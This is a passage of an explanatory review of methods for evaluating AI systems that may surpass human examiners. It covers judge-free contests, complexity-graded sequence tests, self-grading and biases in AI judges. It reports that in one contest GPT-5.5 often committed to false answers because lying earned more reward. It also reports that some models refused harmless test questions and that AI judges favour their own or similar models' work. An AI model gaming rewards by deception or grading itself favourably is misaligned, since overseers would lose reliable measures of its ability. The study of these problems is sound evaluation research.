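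Marro and colleagues take this as a sign that fewer wrong answers will survive as models improve. They may be right, but the method can't detect when two models give the same wrong answer, so the 4 per cent figure understates the problem by an unknown amount.

Marro and colleagues claim only that the available critics failed to prove a surviving answer wrong, not that the answer is correct. They consider this an advantage because the organisers can later submit the old questions and answers to better critics and recalculate the ratings. This is more helpful to someone tracking progress over several years than to someone who has to decide today whether to rely on a model. They also warn that models might learn to make mistakes that no short excerpt reveals, and that the protocol would then give false assurance.

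### How SepaRank works without a judge

A contest between two models can reward a question that is hard for the wrong reason. One model can multiply two large prime numbers and ask the other to factor the product. The first model knows the primes because it chose them, but the other has no practical way to recover them. The question would pass every check in Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, though it shows only that the first model had information the other lacked.

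Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, therefore put each question to several models at once and reward the model that wrote it if the question divides them. They call this approach adversarial psychometrics. They avoid judges because they think a judge would have to be hard to manipulate and at least as capable as the models it judges. The results with weak judges are some evidence against the capability requirement, at least for disputes about a single error in graduate mathematics.

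In a round of SepaRank, one model, the proposer, writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer that the others can't see. Each of the others, the solvers, gives a probability that the committed answer is yes. If there are m solvers, solver i reports pᵢ and the average report is p̄, the proposer's reward is

(4 / m) × Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The reward is four times the variance of the solvers' reports, so it is 0 when all the solvers agree and 1 when half are certain of yes and half are certain of no. Each solver's penalty is the Brier score of its report, calculated against the proposer's committed answer instead of a real event.

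One question from the trial was whether Windsor, Canada, is farther south than Detroit, USA. It is, which surprises many people. Suppose five solvers reported the following probabilities.

| Solver | Probability of yes | Penalty if the proposer committed to yes | Penalty if it committed to no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
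| E | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The average report is 0.6. Squaring each solver's distance from it and averaging the squares gives 0.136, so the proposer's reward is about 0.54, whichever answer it committed to.

The puzzle with the two primes scores nothing under these rules. Its yes-or-no version might be "Does the smaller prime end in 3?" Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 about equally often, so solvers that can't find the factors should all report a probability of about 0.25, which produces no spread. A question about a number the proposer is thinking of fails for the same reason. This defence requires solvers to report probabilities that reflect when they are guessing, which GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model in the trial, often failed to do. Its average penalty was 0.388, but would have been only 0.25 if it had reported 0.5 every time.

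After each round, a program compares every model's reward and average penalty with those of the other models and combines the two into a score. A model's final score is its total over all rounds. Every five rounds, the program also makes high-scoring models more likely to be chosen as solvers, because otherwise proposers could keep earning rewards with questions that only separate strong models from weak ones.

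### The trial with eleven models

Han and colleagues ran ten games of 20 rounds with 11 models. In each round, every model proposed one question, and five of the others answered it. In one version, the question was a short Python program, and the solvers had to predict whether it would return 1 or 0. In the other, proposers wrote their questions in ordinary language. To save money, the researchers ran the models with little or no reasoning. The models also had no tools.

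OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions, and GPT-4o-mini came last. In the program version, GPT-5.5 scored 12.9, GPT-5.4 scored 9.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max came third with 3.3. In the ordinary-language version, the top two were too close to separate. The two versions' rankings had a correlation of 0.93.

SepaRank scores correlated at 0.94 with the models' average on existing benchmarks. For individual tests, the correlation ranged from 0.95 for Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0.61 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems. Han and colleagues also extracted a single common factor from the existing benchmarks, much as Spearman did from his pupils' marks. In a version where the models could reason first, SepaRank correlated at 0.95 with this factor. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, had the same correlation, but it was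 one of the tests used to produce the factor.

These results are encouraging for a test with no answer key, though they are preliminary because there were few games and the margins of error were wide. However, the existing benchmarks measure abilities that people can mark, so if SepaRank and the benchmarks later disagreed about models that surpass people, their earlier agreement wouldn't show which to believe.

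### Disagreement without difficulty

In the program version, the organisers could run each program and check whether its actual output matched the proposer's committed answer. The two matched 87 per cent of the time. False commitments earned 2.4 times the reward of true ones. GPT-5.5, which won the game, made false commitments 41 per cent of the time and often alternated between true and false ones while submitting nearly the same program.

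The proposer's reward depends only on the spread of the solvers' reports, so committing to a false answer can't increase it directly. Han and colleagues suggest that lying divides solvers into those who work out what the program does and those who expect a trick. In one game where models could reason first, a proposer asked whether 2 + 2 equals 4 and committed to the answer "no". Qwen3.7-Max then decided to report 0.5 on that proposer's next question, to limit its penalty to 0.25.

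Suppose the proposer asked about the same sum and committed to no again. If three solvers reported 0.95 and two expected a trick and reported 0.1, the proposer would earn 0.69, more than it earned for the Windsor question, even though every solver could do the sum. The three that answered correctly would each receive a penalty of 0.90.

The ratio of 2.4 may exaggerate the benefit of lying, because GPT-5.5 lied the most and might have written divisive programs anyway. Rewarding divisive programs can still rank models in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.8 had the third-lowest penalty as a solver in the program version but came fifth overall. It was honest 97.5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent of its programs contained explanatory comments, which helped the solvers agree. Most people who use a model to write programs would consider those habits strengths.

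Even honest answers can produce a large spread. One proposer asked whether the solver's own player name was on a list of five. The question is trivial for any solver that has access to its name, but the right answer differs between solvers. If three of five solvers are on the list and all five answer with certainty, the proposer scores 0.96 out of a possible 1.

An earlier benchmark paper, *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), faced a similar problem. It looks for questions that skilled people answer correctly more often than models do, but badly worded questions can appear to qualify. To correct for this, it accounts for disagreement among the most skilled people. SepaRank can't use this correction for models that surpass people, because no group is more skilled than they are, and SepaRank rewards disagreement among the best models.

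Han and colleagues see the ability to anticipate others as part of what they are measuring. They argue that a proposer has to understand a group's abilities and intentions to divide it, and they expect this skill to go with general intelligence. They may be right, but the score then mixes several skills, so someone looking for a model to do mathematics can't tell whether a high scorer is good at mathematics or bluffing.

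When a question is a program, the organisers could remove the advantage of lying by scoring solvers against what the program returns. Somebody would have to determine the right answer to questions in ordinary language, which SepaRank was supposed to make unnecessary.

Proposers can also increase the spread by combining questions. Suppose a strong solver is 95 per cent sure of each of ten unrelated statements and a weaker one is 85 per cent sure. They should then be about 60 and 20 per cent sure that all ten are true, so a gap of 10 points becomes one of 40. Han and colleagues consider this a fair way to make a question harder, and did not see any model do it. Copying was a bigger problem in practice. Models could see earlier rounds, and in the ordinary-language version the share of repeated questions rose from 3 per cent in the first five rounds to 20 per cent in the last five. Some rewards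 therefore went to models that had only reused a successful question.

### Mistakes that every model makes

Neither protocol can detect a mistake that all the models share. If they all treat the same false theorem as true, a benchmarker will accept a proof that relies on it, and no judge or person will see the proof. Such a weakness persisted in KataGo through years of self-play, and language models often make similar errors.

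The protocols differ when one model sees an error that the others miss. In Critique-Resilient Benchmarking, that model can point out the error and supply a witness, which the judges can check even if they all believed the theorem before. A single dissenter can therefore correct everyone else if it is the benchmarker in that contest, since only the benchmarker may criticise the answer. The organisers could allow critics from outside the contest, including people.

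SepaRank gives models a reason to avoid questions that would reveal an error all their rivals share. Suppose five solvers all report 0.95 for a false statement, and the proposer knows it is false and commits to "no". Each solver gets a penalty of 0.90, but the proposer earns nothing because there is no spread among the solvers. It would do better with a question that divides them.

### Ranks that don't show progress

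In both protocols, a score measures a model relative to the other participants. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking sets the average answerer's strength to zero. If every model became two units better at answering questions and wrote questions two units harder, every predicted result and rating would stay the same, so the ratings alone would not show the improvement.

SepaRank's scores are even harder to compare between trials, because the program measures each model's distance from the average in standard deviations, which depend on how widely the models' results vary. Suppose three models have average penalties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. The best is then 1.2 standard deviations ahead of the second. If a weak model with a penalty of 0.40 joins and the other results stay the same, the lead shrinks to 0.4. GPT-5.5's score of 12.9 therefore measures its ability only relative to the other models in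 its trial, and the same score in a later trial with other models might represent far more or far less ability.

Han and colleagues argue that absolute scales cause the trouble, because once models surpass humans, examiners may not know which tasks are both hard and possible to check. Relative scores avoid that problem, but measuring how fast AI is improving requires a fixed point of comparison. Organisers can keep older models in the pool, as chess organisers can with older engines. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking can also reuse old questions, whose difficulty need not change when new models arrive. Han and colleagues outline a variant of SepaRank in which two proposers compete to divide the same solvers and receive Elo ratings, so that a new model can join without replaying every game.

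A fixed point of comparison becomes less useful as models improve beyond it. Once new models answer every old question correctly, the results show only that they are above the old level, so the organisers need a continuous series of models and questions between the old level and the new one. Hernández-Orallo does not need a pool because he calculates a question's difficulty before any person or machine has solved it.

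## A test in bits set by a weaker examiner

An examiner can start from the solution and write a problem that it couldn't solve. For example, it could take the names of the months in order, spell each one backwards, keep the first three letters and add the month's number. The sequence begins yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5. Anyone who knows the rule can work out that enu6 comes next, but someone who sees only the five terms has to find the rule first. The examiner only has to follow the rule, so it can mark an examinee that is much better at finding rules.

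Hernández-Orallo built C-test ONE, published in 2026, from sequences like this one. A small language model is the examiner, and each question has a difficulty in bits before anyone tries to solve it. The test is meant to provide a unit of ability and a way to examine systems that surpass the examiner.

### The original C-test and its rival rules

Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado published the first C-test in 1998. They based it on the view, held by some psychologists, that intelligence is the ability to deal with complexity. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that on this view the most complex questions require the most intelligence, so a formal measure of complexity could produce a formal test. The C-test used programs in a very simple language to generate letter series, and graded each series by Levin's Kt, a measure of complexity that combines a program's length and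 running time.

More than one rule can fit the same letters. The series a, b, b, c, c might follow the rule "write the nth letter n times", which makes the next letter c. It might also follow "write a once, then each later letter twice", which makes it d. The two rules are about equally long, so the C-test excluded this series. It included a series only if every rule of nearly minimal length gave the same continuation, a property Hernández-Orallo calls unquestionability. Showing more terms usually helps, because a wrong rule then needs more exceptions to fit.

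*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports that people did worse as the difficulty rose, and gave very few correct answers from difficulty 8 upwards. In 2007 Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test. But the programs that generated the series contained no knowledge of the world, and without such knowledge, a program that produces a list of English kings can't be much shorter than the list itself.

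### The cost of a rule in English

C-test ONE replaces the simple programming language with a language model, called the reference model, and its rules are in English. In one example from the paper, the examinee sees the sequence Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Montenegro. The rule is "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", so Albania comes next.

A language model gives every token a probability based on the text before it. The number of bits a token takes is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, one with a probability of 1/8 takes 3, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The bits for a rule are the sum of the bits for its tokens. After the names of five countries on the same coast, the word "Mediterranean" is fairly likely, so it takes few bits. A rule with an exception takes more, and so does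 a list of the remaining countries.

The difficulty of a question is

−log₂ P(rule, given the terms shown) + log₂(tokens used)

where the second part counts everything the reference model writes, including its reasoning, while it follows the rule. The calculation uses the cheapest wording that lets the reference model continue the sequence correctly. If it can continue without help, the rule is empty and costs nothing.

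One question alternates between Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, beginning "1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday". The 13 terms shown include only four tastes. Without a hint, the reference model returned to "sweet" after the fourth taste, and the hint "basic tastes" did not help. The hint "5 basic tastes" worked because it made the model add umami. The question's difficulty is 41.8 bits, with 31.6 bits for this hint and 10.2 bits for the 1,184 tokens the model used.

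### How a weak model sets a hard question

In the trial, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model, wrote 151 rules on themes such as snooker and the periodic table. It then ran each rule several times, and for 107 of them the runs agreed well enough on the sequence.

Gemini also wrote rival rules that matched the first terms and then continued differently. A program added simple rivals, such as repeating the terms shown. A question passed if every rival took at least about 21 more bits to encode than the best rule, roughly the number needed to add an exception. For this comparison, the test measured the rules' lengths without using the shown terms, since otherwise "repeat the above" would take almost no bits to encode.

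The main reference model was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and can run on a single small graphics chip. When its bit counts were used, 71 questions passed the check for rivals. Qwen3-14B then had to continue each sequence with the help of a rule or hint, and it succeeded on 51. The examinees saw only the terms and had to get all of the next five right.

One of the hardest questions, with a difficulty of 303 bits, begins red 1, yellow 9, green 21, brown 71. Brown is the fourth snooker ball and is worth 4 points. For the fourth term, the rule multiplies 4 by 4, squares the result to get 256, adds the digits to get 13, adds 4 to get 17 and reverses the digits to get 71. It also halves any even result. Qwen3-14B followed this rule correctly in about 6,000 tokens. None of the 12 examinees got the next five terms right, though each saw 60 terms and had three attempts.

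### The trial with twelve models

The examinees ranged from OLMo-2-7B, a small open model, to Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Difficulty and success had a rank correlation of −0.79, so the examinees generally did worse on harder questions.

| Difficulty in bits | Questions | Correct, all twelve models | Correct, six strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
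| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

A model's ability is the difficulty at which a curve fitted to its results reaches 50 per cent. It is about 160 bits for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9 for OLMo-2-7B. The abilities had a rank correlation of +0.76 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers ten of the 12 models.

These results are good for a test that needs neither an answer key written by experts nor a pool of rivals. But simpler measures predict success nearly as well. The number of characters in the least demanding full rule correlates at −0.70 with success, and leaving out the tokens used gives −0.78. Hernández-Orallo expects the second part of the formula to matter more when questions require much longer reasoning.

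GPT-5.6 Sol's fitted curve falls to one third at 190 bits, and the hardest question is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a supra-intelligence window, where the test could measure models stronger than any examined so far. The window contains only ten questions, and without the hardest it would end at 303 bits. GPT-5.6 Sol was correct on 27 per cent of its attempts in the window, and five of the questions went unsolved by every examinee. A stronger model could therefore do better, but so few questions would measure its ability only roughly.

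GPT-5.6 Sol also may not have been the strongest model in the trial. Anthropic's models refused many questions, perhaps because the strange strings looked like attempts to get around safety filters. Hernández-Orallo let another model answer when this happened, and that model supplied about two fifths of the replies counted as Fable 5.1's.

### What an extra bit means

A program that looked for the rule by universal search, trying wordings from most to least likely under the reference model, would need roughly 2^d steps for a question of d bits. Each extra bit doubles the search, so ten extra bits multiply it by about 1,000. The scale also has a natural zero, where there is nothing to find. Hernández-Orallo therefore regards bits as a ratio scale, which would answer the argument that intelligence has no unit.

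On this scale, GPT-5.6 Sol has 160 bits, about twice Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 77. In steps of search, the two abilities differ by a factor of 2^83, or about 10^25. Both scales fit the results equally well, just as ratings and strengths do in a paired-comparison model. The theory defines a bit of search precisely, but it doesn't determine whether twice as many bits means twice as much ability.

The examinees don't seem to work by this kind of search either. If GPT-5.6 Sol had a fixed amount of computing and each bit doubled its work, its success would drop sharply within a few bits of its limit. On the fitted curve, its success instead falls from two thirds to one third over 61 bits, while the search grows by a factor of about 2 × 10^18. Errors in the difficulties may have stretched the curve, so the real fall could be steeper. But nobody has shown that an added bit means a fixed increase in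 the examinee's work.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models, the smaller Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. On a ratio scale, changing the reference model should multiply every ability by the same number, just as changing from kilograms to pounds does with weights. The abilities were close to proportional, and those measured with Qwen3-8B were about 1.46 times as large as those measured with Qwen3-14B.

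This supports the claim, but individual ratios are still unstable. GPT-5.6 Sol's ability is 2.1 times Flash-Lite's with Qwen3-14B as the reference model, 1.9 times with Qwen3-8B and 1.5 times with Phi-4-reasoning. Each reference model had only 32 to 51 questions, so chance could explain these differences. Showing that one system is twice as capable as another would take many more questions.

### How much depends on the reference model

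The difficulty of a single question can change a great deal with the reference model. The months puzzle is worth 50 bits with Qwen3-14B, which needed only the hint "Month names reversed". It is worth 114 bits with Qwen3-8B and 128 with Phi-4-reasoning, the other two reference models, which both needed the whole rule. A difficulty in bits is therefore meaningless unless the reference model is named.

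The order of the examinees hardly changed between the three versions, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. This is reassuring because rigged reference machines can disrupt the rankings under Legg and Hutter's measure. However, the three language models probably learned from similar text.

The upper end of the scale has less support, because only Qwen3-14B could follow the rules of the ten questions above 190 bits. No question that hard was certified with Qwen3-8B or Phi-4-reasoning. Since an examiner's ability to follow rules limits how hard its questions can be, Hernández-Orallo expects to need a series of reference models, each able to follow harder rules than the last. Each could still be weaker than the systems it examines.

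### Where the difficulties can be wrong

Every difficulty is an upper bound, because a wording that uses fewer bits might also work. For the months puzzle, the hint "Months reversed" would have used 1.5 fewer bits, but nobody tested it. Some errors are probably much larger. Two of the ten questions above 190 bits had rules that spelled out whole lists, such as the days of the week. The six strongest examinees answered one of these correctly on 61 per cent of their attempts and the other on 78 per cent, so both questions were much easier than their difficulties suggest.

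A question can also be harder than its measured difficulty suggests. A hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string, is designed to be easy to compute but hard to reverse. "The first byte of the hash of n" is a short rule, but the terms give the examinee no clue to it. The test includes no such questions because Qwen3-14B can't compute a hash without a calculator. It might include them if the reference model could run programs.

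Another weakness, which matters more for systems that surpass people, is that the check for rival readings covers only those Gemini and a simple program came up with. Three of the 51 questions turned out to have a simpler reading. In one, the terms shown looked like the start of "Mary had a little lamb", and the examinees continued the rhyme. Another used the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. The terms shown were all below 10, so the ordinary Fibonacci numbers fitted just as well. Hernández-Orallo found these cases afterwards, partly because the examinees gave the same "wrong" answer. Without these three questions, the correlation strengthens from −0.79 to −0.84.

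All three were below 150 bits, well short of the top of the scale. But a much stronger examinee might find a short rule that no other model had found, and the test would mark its answer wrong. Agreement among examinees would not reveal the mistake if only one of them found the rule. The examiner could reduce this risk by asking for the rule as well as the next terms, then running the rule and comparing its complexity with that of the official one. To do this, the examiner only needs to be able to follow rules.

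### The dispute with SuperARC

SuperARC, a test from a team led by Hector Zenil of King's College London, does require models to give the rule. Like the C-test, it treats intelligence as the ability to find short descriptions of data, but it led to a much more pessimistic view of language models. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues gave models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that reproduces each sequence. A correct formula earns up to 1 point if it captures a pattern, up to 0.1 if it only lists the positions of the ones, and up to 0.01 if it just prints the sequence.

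GPT-4.5 had the highest average among the language models, at 0.042, and all its formulas were lists of positions. Several newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0 because none of their formulas reproduced the sequence. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues concluded that language models rely on patterns from their training data and that further progress requires combining them with symbolic methods, which search for explicit rules. In King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* (2025), Zenil called SuperARC "a step towards an objective, universal test".

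Hernández-Orallo objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of mostly binary sequences, doesn't exclude rival continuations, and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. He isn't surprised that models mostly print the sequence in such a narrow setting.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues, whose paper appeared before this criticism, defend the choice of binary sequences. Models scored much higher on sequences of whole numbers, which the researchers attribute to memorised formulas. They also note that a computer can easily generate new sequences. The objection about rivals is weaker for the formula test than for a test of predicting the next term, because SuperARC accepts any formula that reproduces the sequence, but it applies fully to a separate experiment in which models had to predict the next digit.

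More seriously, the scoring gives at most a hundredth of a point for printing the sequence, which may be the best possible answer. Most short binary sequences have no description much shorter than themselves. The zeros are also doubtful as a measure of ability. Models that write working software can print a short string, so the zeros probably reflect the very brief prompt or how the models interpreted it. The researchers instead see them as evidence that newer models have become worse at finding rules while improving on tests designed around people.

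Their own method, which looks up short programs in a large catalogue, gets a perfect score of 1 by design. It also supplies the compression measure used to score the language models. Hernández-Orallo kept his reference models out of the ranking for this reason. When he tested two of them separately, each model's results fitted its own difficulty ratings better than the other's.

The two sides also disagree about whether knowledge is part of intelligence. A person who had never heard of umami could not answer the question about tastes, however well they reasoned. SuperARC is designed to remove the advantage of knowing such facts, while C-test ONE counts that knowledge as part of ability. C-test ONE has better evidence for comparing systems that will do human work, because its ranking broadly agrees with results on many other tasks, whereas SuperARC places GPT-5.2 below o1-mini, a small model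 from 2024.

### Beyond sequences

Sequence problems suit this method because the examiner can choose the rule first. Some scientific problems also allow this, such as finding the equation behind a curve. But a medical researcher can't choose a cure and then generate the disease it treats. Hernández-Orallo suggests small games as a next step, with difficulty based on the simplest description of a good strategy. Games would test more kinds of ability, but only in worlds that a program can run.

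The hardest sequences are also unrepresentative of hard problems in general. Seven of the ten sequences above 190 bits involve five or more operations, often in an arbitrary chain like the one in the snooker question. Skill at untangling these chains may be poor evidence of skill at finding the often simple laws behind natural phenomena.

Developers could also generate unlimited practice questions the way the examiner does and mark them automatically. A system could then become excellent at sequences without improving at anything else. The agreement with the Epoch index comes from models whose developers could not have trained them for C-test ONE, and it might disappear if developers started doing so.

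## Models that grade themselves

Human examiners and fixed examining models fall behind as AI systems improve. Only the system itself always keeps pace with its own improvement, so self-evaluation is an obvious candidate to replace external benchmarks.

A developer can use a model's marks for its own answers as a training signal, or offer them to other people as evidence of how good the model is. Suppose a model answers half of a set of questions correctly, and when it marks its work it accepts 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. Of the answers it accepts, 60 per cent are right, so they are better training material than its average output. But the marks also give the model a score of 75 per cent when its real score is 50, so they would mislead anyone who took them as evidence of how good it is.

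### Calibration and self-rewarding models

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic asked language models for the probability that their own answers were correct, and found that larger models were fairly well calibrated on many kinds of question. This is the best argument for using self-evaluation as evidence, because anyone could work out a calibrated model's exam score from its average confidence, without an answer key.

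However, checking whether a model is calibrated requires an answer key. A model that is calibrated on questions people can mark may be overconfident on questions they can't. This practical difficulty adds to the theoretical limits on what any program can certify about itself. Calibration doesn't guarantee a useful training signal either. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and reports 60 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use those identical scores to choose which answers to keep.

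In 2024 Weizhe Yuan and colleagues at Meta trained a model using its own grades. In each of three rounds, the model wrote several answers to each request, graded them and learned to prefer the ones with higher grades. It became better at both answering and grading, but the main evidence that its answers improved came from GPT-4, acting as an outside judge.

Developers have since found other ways to train models without outside grading. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, survey methods that reward a model for being certain or for giving the same answer repeatedly. If a model gives the same wrong answer in six of ten attempts, rewarding agreement may raise that to ten, making the model more consistent but no more accurate. The survey warns that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to miscalibration,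 shared errors and exploitation. The gains from self-training also seem to stop quickly, as Song and colleagues found.

### An evaluator that improves with the system

The most developed attempt to get past this limit comes from a team based mainly at Cambridge. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, started from coding agents that edit their own code and keep the versions that pass more tests. In a blog post about the work, Iacob and colleagues explain that such agents improve until they saturate the test and then stall. Their solution is to improve the evaluator too, but only at set times:

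1. Agents edit their code to produce new versions, both of the agents that do the task and of the evaluators that grade them. The underlying language model stays the same.
2. One evaluator is frozen and grades all the task agents until the next checkpoint.
3. At the checkpoint, the program tests the frozen evaluator and its challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers or human verdicts.
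4. If a challenger does better, it becomes the new frozen evaluator, and the program deletes every score that depended on the old one.

The comparison in step 3 uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values consistent with its results, so a challenger can't take over after a few lucky verdicts. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets an estimate of about 64 per cent, while one that is right on 85 of 100 gets about 78 per cent.

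Deleting the old scores adds a lot of computation, because the new evaluator has to regrade some of the old work. The checkpoints get further apart as the search goes on, which limits the regrading. When the researchers kept the old scores in a control experiment, the rankings before and after the evaluator was replaced had a correlation of at least 0.90, so the new evaluator hardly influenced the search.

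### What the evolved evaluators achieved

The clearest success was in programming. On a benchmark called DeepSWE, the program developed an AI code reviewer alongside the coding agent, and used the reviewer's verdicts as well as the benchmark's tests. With the model set to low reasoning effort, the resulting agent passed 82.1 per cent of tasks kept out of the search. An agent from a similar search with a fixed evaluator passed 75.0 per cent, and the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 68.8 per cent in a standard setup. These scores come from the benchmark's own tests, so they are good evidence that the evolved reviewer helped as a training signal.

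Scientific papers have no such tests. The paper reviewer's anchor was a set of real decisions to accept or reject papers. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8 per cent of the papers by the evolved writer and 21.8 per cent of those by the writer from the fixed-evaluator search, which had a similar cost. One panel member came from the evolved system itself, but the gap is about as large without it, at 42 against 26 per cent. But no human reviewer saw the papers, and the AI reviewers' acceptance rates for the evolved writer's papers ranged from 2 to 81 per cent. The evolved writer was better at satisfying AI reviewers, which may or may not mean that it wrote better papers.

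In mathematics, which system scored higher depended on who graded the proofs. The evolved system's best proof writer averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an older, hand-designed system. But the scores included marks from the evolved system's own grader. Without those marks, the evolved system's writer averaged 4.03 and the older system 4.08. The margins of error are much larger than either difference, so the evidence doesn't show which system writes better proofs.

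Iacob and colleagues also tried to correct a bias toward AI-written papers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted these 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so they rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that the previous one had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30 per cent of both AI and human papers and still agreed with 80 per cent of the human decisions. But this procedure treats every acceptance of an AI paper by the old reviewer as a mistake. If an AI writer became better than the human authors, it would teach the reviewer to reject good papers.

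Self-evaluation here still depends on an external benchmark, which serves as the anchor. Iacob and colleagues think some ground truth must remain to stop the evaluators from drifting, and acknowledge that this limits the evaluation to what that ground truth can already measure. Nobody could label a new anchor for work that surpasses human experts. Scores from a changing evaluator also cannot track progress, since a 60 from a strict grader may reflect more ability than an 80 from its lenient predecessor.

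### Do models favour their own work?

The best-known objection to self-evaluation is that models favour their own output. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and those written by people or other models. The models chose their own disproportionately often. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

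The researchers suspected that models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own work, using only 500 articles, and the models' preference for it grew with their ability to recognise it. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend. This correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

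A model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. It may also choose its own answer when it is worse, out of confusion, since a model that got a question wrong is likely to judge other answers to it poorly. To separate confusion from favouritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions on which the judge's own answer had lost to a better one, and replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question. A judge that was only confused should choose the replacement as often as it chose its own answer.

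On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers over correct ones about 35 per cent of the time, and other models' wrong answers equally often. Llama 3.3 70B did favour itself, choosing its own wrong answers 65 per cent of the time and other models' 42 per cent. Across all the experiments, the control could explain all but 10.4 per cent of the apparent self-preference. In a repeat of the news summary test, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries. That result depends on GPT-5's judgement of which summaries were inferior.

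Self-preference seems to be real but much smaller than the early studies suggested, and it varies with the task. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found almost none in cybersecurity exams. GPT-5.4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same set of answers from GPT-5.4 and other models. The two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gained only 0.22 percentage points by grading itself. The choice of judge mattered more in *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help without being asked. GPT-5.5 came first when its predecessor GPT-5.4 was the judge, but Qwen3.5-397B came first when the judge was Claude Opus 4.7 or Kimi K2.6. This is probably because judging whether help is useful leaves more room for preference than grading most exam answers.

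### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using a different model as the judge removes self-preference, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the model it grades. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge, without an answer key, the answers 39 models gave to 8,707 hard exam questions. They separately measured how similar the models in each pair were, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right, so the measure counts only agreement beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance.

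Judge models gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this is legitimate, because better models resemble good judges more. But after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct, compared with 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 per cent and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51 per cent.

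Shared mistakes also make a second judge less useful. Suppose two graders mark the same 1,000 answers right or wrong, and each makes a mistake on 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 10 answers. They agree on 820 answers, and only 1.2 per cent of those verdicts are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every answer, and 10 per cent of the verdicts are wrong. Someone who sees only the verdicts might take the perfect agreement as a sign of quality.

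Real judges are often closer to the second case. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked each judge to vote several times on which of two answers was better. For judges in the MiniMax family, the correlation between errors was about 0.7. At that correlation, the two graders in the example would both be wrong on 73 answers. For judges in the Qwen3 family, the correlation was above 0.94, and extra votes hardly helped. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3 per cent of the time with one vote and 48.2 per cent with five.

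Mixing different models as judges has limited benefit, because they tend to disagree with people on the same comparisons. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) compared the judgments of inexpensive models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with human votes from LMArena. All three models disagreed with the human on 15.8 per cent of comparisons, but if their disagreements had been independent, the figure would have been only 3.5 per cent. Each comparison had just one voter, so the human may have chosen badly in some of these cases.

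Goel and colleagues also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared the errors of models from different developers within each group. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since. If it continues, outside judges will increasingly share the errors of the models they grade, just when people depend on those judges most.

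### When someone replaces the judge

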